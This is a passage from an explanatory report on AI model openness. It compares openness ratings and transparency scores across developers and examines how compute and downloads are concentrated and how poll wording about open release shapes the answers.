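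The scale combines several questions into a single ranking. For example, a developer can host a model and release it in stages at the same time, because staged release is a timetable and hosting is a type of access. A company that describes its training data in detail but keeps the weights private doesn't fit anywhere on the scale.

### Scoring each part

The Linux Foundation's *The Model Openness Framework* (Basdevant et al., 2024) uses "completeness" for how many parts of a model the developer releases and "openness" for whether the licenses let people use those parts freely. It lists 17 parts, including the architecture, the parameters, sample outputs and an inventory file that gives the license of each part. If a developer published everything but banned commercial use, the release would be complete but not open. DeepSeek-R1 is closer to the opposite, with a very permissive license for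 an incomplete set of parts.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) rated models on 14 features, such as training data, weights, code, scientific papers and license. A model gets 1 point for each open feature, half a point for each partly open one and nothing for each closed one. They had started a public table of chatbots in July 2023, and later turned it into the European Open Source AI Index, which is designed for people who need advice on choosing a model and don't want to read an enormous table (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld 2025).

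Under the 2024 scheme, a developer who published both the original and the fine-tuned weights earned 2 of the 14 points, the same as for a preprint and a model card (a short description of a model and its limits). Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted every item equally for simplicity, and said that other purposes might call for a different weighting. Someone worried about misuse should care far more about the model's weights than about the model card, and someone looking for the source of a bias should care most about the data. The separate ratings are therefore more useful than the total.

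### The Open Source AI Definition and the training data

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024. The definition is a pass-or-fail test, not a score. A system qualifies if its developer provides the weights, the code and "data information" on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. Data information means a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

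The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* explains why the organization didn't require the release of training data. Anyone who distributes a large dataset internationally has to deal with privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets. All Things Open gives the example of the European Union, where copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. Requiring publication would limit open-source developers to smaller datasets and prevent them from using medical records at all, while closed developers would face neither restriction.

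Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had argued a few months earlier that full disclosure of data is the key to meaningful openness. They accepted that experts should examine some datasets in private, such as those that might contain images of child abuse. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its OLMo models, so full disclosure is possible for a useful model, though it may not be lawful for a hospital.

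The compromise of describing training data instead of releasing it works better for rebuilding a model than for checking one. An engineer might be able to assemble a similar dataset from a good description, but a patient couldn't use it to find out whether the developer used a particular medical record, and a researcher couldn't use it to find out whether the training data included the questions on a test.

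Some journalists misunderstood the compromise. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* reported that developers must share their training data, while BigDATAwire (2024) correctly reported that the definition does not require this. The Open Source Initiative's own wording may have contributed to the misunderstanding, since the questions and answers in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describe open-source AI as freely available with "all necessary code, data and parameters".

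Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that the "one size fits all" approach was flawed and that the organization should have helped to define a spectrum. But customers and courts often need a yes-or-no answer. The advocacy group Open Future said in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) that the definition's main value was making clear what is not open-source AI. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a text on "shared language" for AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the Open Source Initiative.

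### Five models compared

The OLMo entries below come mainly from the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo*, the Llama entries from Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, and the Kimi K3 entries from The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Kimi K3's license entry refers to an earlier model from January 2026, which the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* covers. The DeepSeek and Claude entries draw on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what AI companies disclose.

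| | OLMo 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 | Kimi K3 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Published, on request | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Published | Withheld, but DeepSeek gave its size | Withheld and only vaguely described | Not in the announced release | Withheld |
| Code | Training and fine-tuning code | Not enough to repeat the training | Scripts for running the model | Parts of the infrastructure | Withheld |
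| License | Standard open-source | Standard open-source | Meta's own, with restrictions | Modified open-source license for K2.5 | None, only terms of service |
| Documentation | Papers, model card and descriptions of the data | Technical report | Model card with little detail | Technical report | Mostly about risks and safeguards |

Of these five, only OLMo clearly meets the Open Source Initiative's definition. Llama 3 fails it because of both the data and the license.

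License restrictions can serve different purposes. Llama's clause about companies with more than 700 million monthly users protects Meta from large rivals rather than the public from harm. Other clauses address harm, but they can be weak. Llama 2's license forbids users from claiming that a human wrote the model's output, so a person who posts the output without comment has probably complied. The license of BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, goes further and requires users to say that a machine wrote the text.

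### Openwashing

Openwashing means calling a product open when its maker withholds or restricts important parts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accused AI companies of using the word "open" to win goodwill while keeping quiet about how they trained their models. They compared this to fair trade coffee, which began as a movement to get farmers better terms. Companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé then adopted the label, and its standards weakened.

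A 2024 audit covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers described them as open. OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond weights, and the models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks. Almost half of the text generators would have counted as open if open weights were enough, but only a handful would have if the researchers had required open instruction-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

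The image generators provided the best evidence that publishing data matters. Stable Diffusion was the most open of the six, and outsiders audited its training images. They found pornography and misogynistic content, which they could not have checked for in a secret dataset.

The audit is less convincing about motives. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that companies hide their data to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny, and copyright lawsuits make this plausible. But a company might also hide data to keep it from competitors, and its documents would look the same either way. The researchers also claim that openwashing takes funding away from more open projects, but they did not measure this.

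Whether a release counts as openwashing depends on what the developer says about it. OpenAI withheld the data for gpt-oss but called the models open-weight, which was accurate. In August 2025, the privacy company Proton called its assistant Lumo open source, and the European Open Source AI Index found that nothing about it was open. A model accused of openwashing can still be more open than others. The index's researchers trace openwashing in language models back to Google's BERT in 2018, yet BERT scores higher on their list than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss.

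### The newest rankings

The European Open Source AI Index ranked 123 systems on August 27, 2026. The top four were YuLan from a Chinese university, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, BLOOMZ and OLMo. DeepSeek-R1 was 66th, Kimi K2.5 was 82nd, Llama 4 was 86th, Llama 3 was 117th, and Lumo was last. Small differences in rank mean little because many systems seem to have the same score.

Universities, nonprofits and public projects rank highest on this list, and large companies mostly rank lower. Nationality is a poor guide to openness, since one Chinese model ranks first and another, Alibaba's Qwen, ranks 118th. European models are not always very open either. When the French company Mistral released its Mistral 3 family in December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index welcomed a powerful European model but judged it "lightweight on openness".

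Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced its own openness index that month. It gave OLMo 89 out of 100 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 67. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, the company rates each component from 0 to 3 using what the developer itself has published, and withheld information about an original model can limit the score of anything built on it.

Tülu, an adaptation of Llama 3.1 by the Allen Institute for AI, shows the problem that rule addresses. It ranks 33rd on the European list, while Llama 3.1 itself ranks 89th. The institute documented its own work well, but it could not publish the data Meta had used for Llama 3.1.

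### Whether publishers of weights disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, covering how they built it, what it can do and how people use it. Publishing the weights earns one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies, five of which had published their main model's weights.

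| Company | Score | Weights of its main model |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Published |
| Writer | 72 | Withheld |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Published |
| Anthropic | 46 | Withheld |
| Google | 41 | Withheld |
| Amazon | 39 | Withheld |
| OpenAI | 35 | Withheld |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Published |
| Meta | 31 | Published |
| Alibaba | 26 | Published |
| Mistral | 18 | Withheld |
| Midjourney | 14 | Withheld |
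| xAI | 14 | Withheld |

The scores give only weak support to the claim that openness brings transparency. The companies that published weights averaged 50 points and the others 35, but much of the gap comes from IBM, without which the open average falls to 39. The open group's median is lower, at 32 against 37. If each open company is paired with each closed one, the open company scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs. A sample of 13 can't establish a general rule, but among these companies, publishing weights was not a reliable sign of disclosing much else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also warns against assuming that a company that publishes weights is transparent in other ways.

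The two kinds of company also tend to disclose different things, as DeepSeek and Anthropic illustrate:

| Topic | Points earned by DeepSeek-R1 | Points earned by Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 25% |
| Computing used in training | 44% | 0% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 0% |
| How the company acquired the data | 17% | 25% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 80% |
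| How people use the model | 0% | 60% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 57% |

DeepSeek discloses more than Anthropic about how it built its model, but less about the model's risks and how people use it. The type of release explains part of the difference, because a company that hosts its model can study how people use it, while nobody can monitor every downloaded copy. This doesn't excuse DeepSeek's low score on risks, since it could have tested the model before release and published the results.

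The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies, including IBM and AI21 Labs, filled in their own reports, while Wan and colleagues had to search for information about the other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic. The seven that reported scored considerably higher.

Comparisons with earlier years also need caution. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 questions were new and only 9 were unchanged. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4.

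IBM's results show that a developer's openness rating depends on what the audit measures. Its Granite models received the highest score in the history of the transparency index, but a newer Granite model ranks only 71st on the European list. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that it rates developers, while the European list rates what they have published with a particular system. IBM earned credit for letting outside auditors see its training data, but the public can't download that data.

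### The case for two categories

There is a good argument for keeping the simple division between open and closed models, although the audits make it look crude. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded weights, however well it has documented them. OLMo and Llama 3 are near opposite ends of the European list, but neither developer could recall its model if it turned out to be dangerous.

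For questions about misuse, the release of the weights matters more than all the other features combined, so a scheme that gives it 2 points out of 14 understates its importance. For questions about bias, copyright or scientific research, dividing models by whether their weights are released is nearly useless, because it ignores the training data. People who disagree about "open models" can both be right if they have different questions in mind and don't say which.

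In March 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected the choice between proprietary and open models, saying that it is "proprietary and open". This is a fair description of the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta all offer both kinds of model, and many customers use both. It also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone involved. But a developer still has to either publish a particular set of weights or keep it private, and Huang's description doesn't help with that decision.

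### Documents and use

Auditors mostly check whether a document or file exists, and they can't always tell how good it is. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that their assessment of training data is fairly superficial, because the datasets are huge and developers often combine and edit them in ways that are hard to trace. Wan and colleagues sometimes gave a company a point for admitting that it lacked a piece of information and naming whoever had it, although the public still didn't have the information.

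A high score also doesn't show that anyone uses what the developer published. The European list gives a rough indication of use by naming the model each system builds on. Outside developers adapted a Llama model for 17 of the 123 systems and OLMo for none. Llama had a head start, and the list covers only some of the models in circulation. Still, many developers evidently chose a model they could adapt over one they could fully inspect.

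This weakens the argument that openness makes models safe because many people examine them. OLMo's published data makes thorough inspection possible, but someone still has to do it, and none of these indexes counts the inspections done or the faults found.

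## Who can train and run the models: computing power and concentration

Even when a developer publishes every part of a model, outsiders need computing power to train or run it. In 2023, Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo wrote that "an era of LLM democratization" had begun, in which small open models were spreading control over AI. Whether they were right depends on whether control means training a model, hosting it for others or using it, since these require very different amounts of computing power.

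### The argument that openness leaves power where it is

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, quoted Schneier and Waldo in order to disagree with them. The three researchers later made their case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), published in *Nature*.

They acknowledge that openness can let outsiders examine a system's code, data and documentation (transparency), run it for their own purposes (reusability), and build on it, for instance by fine-tuning (extensibility). The most open models offer all three, and the researchers consider this valuable. But building a large model takes other resources, most of which don't come with a release.

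| Input | What people can get freely | What stays in a few hands |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Some of the software that runs on the chips | The chips, and Nvidia's proprietary CUDA software for training on them |
| Data | Large collections of web text, such as Common Crawl and the Pile | The money and staff to clean and combine them |
| Labor | Almost nothing, since companies rarely describe it | Thousands of hours of labeling and rating, often by badly paid contractors |
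| Development frameworks | PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main toolkits for building models | Control over the toolkits, which Meta and Google created and pay to maintain |

Computing power is the hardest of these to get around. Widder and colleagues considered the nonprofit EleutherAI perhaps the most open developer, but in 2023 even it depended on sponsors that included cloud companies and Google. BLOOM's makers used a French public supercomputer, which Widder and colleagues call a rare exception. Free data also requires a lot of work. BLOOM's makers combined and filtered 498 datasets.

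Sharing data can benefit the powerful most. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization, decided not to open its language data to everyone because most Māori lack the resources to profit from it. It believes that publishing the data would let others colonize Māori digitally.

The argument about frameworks is weaker. Three of PyTorch's four lead contributors in 2023 worked for Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch's popularity made it easier for Meta to use outside work in its products. But OpenAI also used PyTorch for its GPT models, so the framework helps Meta's main rivals too and gives Meta only limited power over them.

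Widder and colleagues also describe how companies have profited from open projects. In 1999, IBM invested $1 billion in Linux, partly to weaken Microsoft. Google released Android as open-source software and attracted developers whose apps made it more popular. Britain's competition regulator later found that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly in mobile systems. Amazon built its own version of the open database MongoDB and sold it as a cloud service. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that the leak of Meta's LLaMA model had given Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

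The Nature article concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase it. The first conclusion is modest and plausible. The second is harder to support with these cases, which show big companies can profit from open software but not that markets would have been less concentrated without it. IBM's investment, for example, helped a competitor to the dominant company. The free labor Meta gained did not keep it ahead, partly because improvements to the tools around a model are available to everyone.

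In an interview with the AI Now Institute before the 2026 AI summit in India, Whittaker called open-source AI "narrative arbitrage", meaning that companies use the good reputation of open-source software to promote something that works differently. She granted that open models have practical uses, but said they do not give anyone else a large company's distribution network, established customers or economies of scale. She thought governments outside the United States and China were attracted to openness because they feared depending on those two countries.

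### Training stays expensive

Recent figures strongly support the claim that few organizations can train the most capable models. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips now provide more computing power per dollar, but training costs have still grown 3.5-fold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

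Those estimates count only part of the price of the chips, because a company can reuse them for other work. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, they also leave out earlier experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese company that publishes weights. The two Chinese companies had to disclose their spending when they went public.

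| Company and period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 23% |

The two Chinese companies spent 3% to 4% as much as OpenAI. A company can therefore publish strong models without OpenAI's budget, but it still needs far more money than most universities or start-ups have.

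Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders may save money by learning which ideas worked for them. If so, it would spend a larger share of its budget on final training and a smaller share on experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. If the explanation is right, open models spread the results of expensive research more than the ability to do it.

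The leading AI companies' budgets have also grown since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Building a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Open models improved over the same period, so openness evidently didn't prevent ownership from becoming more concentrated, though this doesn't mean it caused the change. Chip production is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip,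 according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI separately estimated OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The best-funded developers together probably used less than half. The rest was available for other work, including running open models, but mostly through the companies that own the chips.

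Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. This figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so these companies can use more than they own. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest sites had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales.

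By one estimate, Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's dashboard lists a higher capacity for Colossus 2, equal to 1.5 million H100s, which would put Horinger nearer 5%.

Another report suggests China may be catching up faster. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg story that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data center filled with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At the same ratio of computing to power, a gigawatt would run chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, nearly a third of Colossus 2. That estimate is probably too high because some of the gigawatt must go to cooling. The story also relies on one anonymous source. China's chip supply limits how many such sites it can fill. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How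 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power but publish most of the best open models, which complicates the critics' argument. A company evidently doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to make a model that millions of people want. But these companies still have access to thousands of chips, so they have widened the group of developers without opening it to everybody.

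### What "anyone can run it" requires

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Anyone with enough storage can download them, but running the model is harder because a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, confirms the figure of 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, often has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 35 of them:

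2,800 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 35

Moonshot stores most of the weights in a compressed format that takes about half a byte per parameter. This reduces the total to about 1,400 gigabytes, which would take 18 accelerators to hold. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer would be enough. But the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can be up to a million tokens long.

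Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, under 4% of its total, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces calculation but saves little memory, because each piece of text may require a different part of the model.

Eighteen accelerators is therefore close to the minimum for that type of chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64, because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share the work. Anyone may run Kimi K3, but a large cloud company can do so more cheaply because it could divide the cost of such a system among thousands of customers. A hospital with a few dozen users would have trouble keeping the system busy.

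Most open models are much smaller. The table applies the same calculation to others, assuming half a byte per parameter and counting only the weights.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Accelerators with 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model downloaded in 2025 | 406 million | 0.2 gigabytes | A small part of one |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | Less than a fifth of one |
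| Larger gpt-oss model | About 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 gigabytes | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 |

The claim that anyone can run an open model is true of the first two, provided the person has a decent laptop. Only an organization with a server room or a cloud account, or a very wealthy hobbyist, can run the last two.

### Hosting: more choice, but not for everything

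People can use a large open model without owning the machines that run it, which is the best reply to the hardware argument. Any company with enough chips can host the model and sell access. NVIDIA, for example, offers a trial version of Kimi K3 on its service. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output, so sending the model a million tokens and getting back 200,000 costs $6.

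Open models have more possible hosts than closed ones. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July, but once it published the weights, customers could use other hosts instead of waiting for it to buy more chips. A closed developer can also offer its model through several cloud providers, but it chooses them and can end the arrangement.

Whether this spreads power depends on who the hosts are. If most of them rent machines from the same few cloud companies, those companies earn money whichever host or model a customer chooses. The ownership figures make this likely but don't show it, because they cover all AI computing, not just the hosting of open models. Measuring concentration in hosting would require knowing each host's share of the text that open models produce. The market may have many competing sellers who all depend on a few suppliers.

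### Who publishes and who downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of downloads. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to the full records. To avoid counting automatic downloads, they counted at most one per user per day, and for most comparisons they included only models less than a year old.

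Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, first as hobbyists adapted Stable Diffusion and later as Chinese models became popular. The share for companies of all kinds fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share for individuals without a listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each developer's market share and adding up the results:

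*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* is 0.10 if ten developers have 10% each, and 0.40 if one has 60% and four others have 10% each. By this measure, concentration fell considerably through 2024 but began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together reached 14% of recent downloads. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

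Openness has therefore let thousands of people publish models that others want, and the leading publishers have changed within a few years, which Widder and colleagues' argument might not lead readers to expect. But many of these people adapted a model that a large company had trained. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to fit smaller machines, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These groups help people who lack powerful hardware, but they depend on others to train new models. Repackaging also makes the national figures less clear than they look, because a Chinese model that an international group has repackaged can count as the group's own.

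Downloads are also a poor measure of use. One download can serve a million people if a cloud company hosts the model, or nobody if a hobbyist never opens it. The study doesn't cover other download sites, and it ends before the largest open models of 2026 appeared.

Most downloads were of models that almost any computer can run. The median size of downloaded models rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, and Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times the size of the 2025 median. The average rose from 827 million to about 20 billion over the same period because a few users with powerful machines pulled it up.

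### Small models, bargaining power and the closed alternative

Small models are a good answer to the claim that only rich organizations can use AI on their own terms. For example, Whittaker's own app, Signal, uses a small open model to find faces in photos so that people can blur them, and the photos never leave the phone. This gives users control over that task, but it doesn't help someone who needs a model as capable as Kimi K3.

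Overall AI use still seems concentrated in closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite research that put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, and open models have become more popular since. They also don't show that customers lacked a choice or couldn't switch, since many may prefer a closed model because it is better or easier to use.

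Customers can benefit from the option to use an open model even if they never switch, because a company that could move its work has a stronger position when it negotiates with OpenAI or Anthropic. This bargaining power would not appear in download or usage figures. Researchers could look for it by comparing the prices of closed models before and after a similar open model appears, although prices also fall because chips and software improve.

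Defenders of open models can also point out that, on the evidence here, closed release spreads power no better than open release. Closed developers need the same chips, data and labor, and they also decide who may host the model, on what terms and for how long. Publishing the weights removes most of that control, even if training stays as concentrated as before.

This reply rebuts anyone who uses the figures on computing power to defend closed models, but Widder and colleagues don't use them that way. They say explicitly that they are not judging whether openness is good or bad in general. They object when companies and lawmakers treat the release of a model as a substitute for limiting the power of large technology companies. A government could promote openness and also limit that power, for example by enforcing competition law against cloud companies while paying for public computers on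 which universities can train their own models.

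## What polls and experiments show about the effect of frames

People who talk about "democratization" or "doomers" presumably expect these words to influence their audience. Experiments can show whether they do, while a poll that asks everyone the same question shows only how people answer that wording.

### Polls about open release

YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that AI Impacts describes as a "pro-caution advocacy organization". According to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The institute called this a two-to-one margin, which is correct among those who took a side, but 30% did not, so opponents fell short of a majority.

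The institute sensibly simplified the question because it thought most people would not know what a model's weights are, but the simpler wording leaves some doubt about what people were opposing. The result also applies only to powerful models. Someone who opposes releasing those might not mind the release of a small model that runs on a laptop.

In the same poll, 68% of voters thought companies that called for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. The poll took place in the month when Bill Gurley accused AI incumbents of spreading a negative message about open source. At that time, the accusation of regulatory capture had not persuaded most voters.

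In June 2024 the institute polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI but gave no figure for this. It did report that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Hardly anyone wants terrorists to have such tools, so the result is weak evidence of how people view open models in general.

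A third poll by the institute, in July 2024, tested an argument for open models that was popular on the American right. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, thought open source could counter political bias in AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported that only 31% of Trump's voters agreed. The institute also asked people to choose between more secure models that would keep advanced AI from China and less secure models that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the more secure models by 43 points. Robertson concluded that few people accept the free speech argument, but the question told respondents that the models protecting free speech were less secure, which advocates of open models dispute.

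Polls from 2026 about open release are hard to find. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters that June, and none of the 35 questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) is about open release. On the closest question, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries.

In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Opponents of open weights might prefer to cite this result, because developers can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. But the question didn't mention downloads or give any argument against an off switch, so the result doesn't show that 86% of voters would give up open models to get one.

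China's state broadcaster CGTN asked about open models in July 2026, after reports that the American government might restrict Chinese ones. In *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), 89.6% of respondents said that AI models can develop quickly only through open use, and 90.1% said that talk of a Chinese AI threat was really about American control. The 4,717 respondents chose to answer on CGTN's own platforms within 24 hours, so the figures are nearly useless as a measure of world opinion. They are better evidence of the frame CGTN wanted to promote, which matches the one Lupano found in the official Chinese press.

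### How a question can produce an opinion

Many people know little about the models in this debate. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 31% had heard of DeepSeek. 67% had heard of "Meta AI / Llama", but Meta AI is also the name of an assistant in Meta's apps, so fewer people may have heard of the downloadable Llama models.

People who have never thought about open weights can still answer a question about them, but they have to work out an answer on the spot from whatever is in the question, such as a familiar word, an example of a danger or a list of options. "Open source" may remind one person of free software and another of a security leak. Their answers are sincere but may change if the question is worded differently.

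The alternatives a poll offers can change how many people support a policy. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the same people twice about a ban on new data centers in their community, wording the ban identically both times. When the only alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, 38% did (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Some of the 57% evidently wanted safety rules and picked the ban because it was the closest option available.

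Support for federal oversight of AI in the same poll varied from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. The highest figure came from a choice between "regulatory guardrails" and "no regulation", which only 8% chose. But under the "no regulation" option, people would still be responsible for using AI illegally. Advocates of open models often defend this position as regulating uses instead of models, and more than 8% might have chosen it if the poll had described it that way. The guardrails option also mentioned preventing bioweapons. A majority supported oversight in every version, so the wording probably affected the size of the majority more than whether there was one.

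The AI Policy Institute deserves credit for publishing its questions in full, since readers couldn't otherwise check for these problems or see when a question covers too much at once. In January 2025 it asked about banning exports of powerful models to China, and mentioned a threat to open-source AI as one of several objections (AI Policy Institute, 2025). A respondent who supported the ban might have cared a great deal about open models but worried more about terrorism.

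### The China frame

Both sides' arguments about China assume that the public cares about the race. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports mixed views. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in late June, before Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, and found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Another 34% thought it was somewhat important, and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of people under 30.

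Americans were also unsure who was winning. Of those polled, 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and a third did not know. The strongest models at the time were American, so many people seem to have picked up the idea of a race without learning who was ahead, or they may have been thinking of something other than the best language models.

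Pollsters have often asked people to weigh leadership against safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In September, Politico's pollsters asked about slowing down, and the public was split, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

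| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 (Robertson) | Keep Americans safe from AI, or keep the United States ahead of China | Safety by 15 points |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 (Robertson) | Secure models that keep AI from China, or less secure ones that might protect free speech | Keeping AI from China by 43 points |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
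| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Keep AI from America's enemies and keep its advantage, or give developers freedom to innovate | 71% to 17% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Whether it is acceptable to slow down to reduce the risk, and perhaps fall behind | Split |

More respondents favored safety than competition with China in some of these questions, while in others they favored competition with China over free speech and innovation by wide margins. These results may be consistent, since a person can rank safety first, competition with China second and developers' freedom third. But a campaigner on either side could find a poll that supports their position. "Stricter rules" may also sound milder than "slow down", which might explain part of the difference between the Change Research and Politico results. However, the polls had different samples and took place five months apart,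 so nobody can be sure that the wording was responsible.

We also can't tell from people's opinions about leadership which products they will use. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

In Politico's poll, 63% of American respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. By the usual definition, that makes most of the respondents "doomers", a term some people use as an insult. Many who held this belief were still unwilling to fall behind other countries, so the belief does not commit people to a particular policy.

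### Power and innovation

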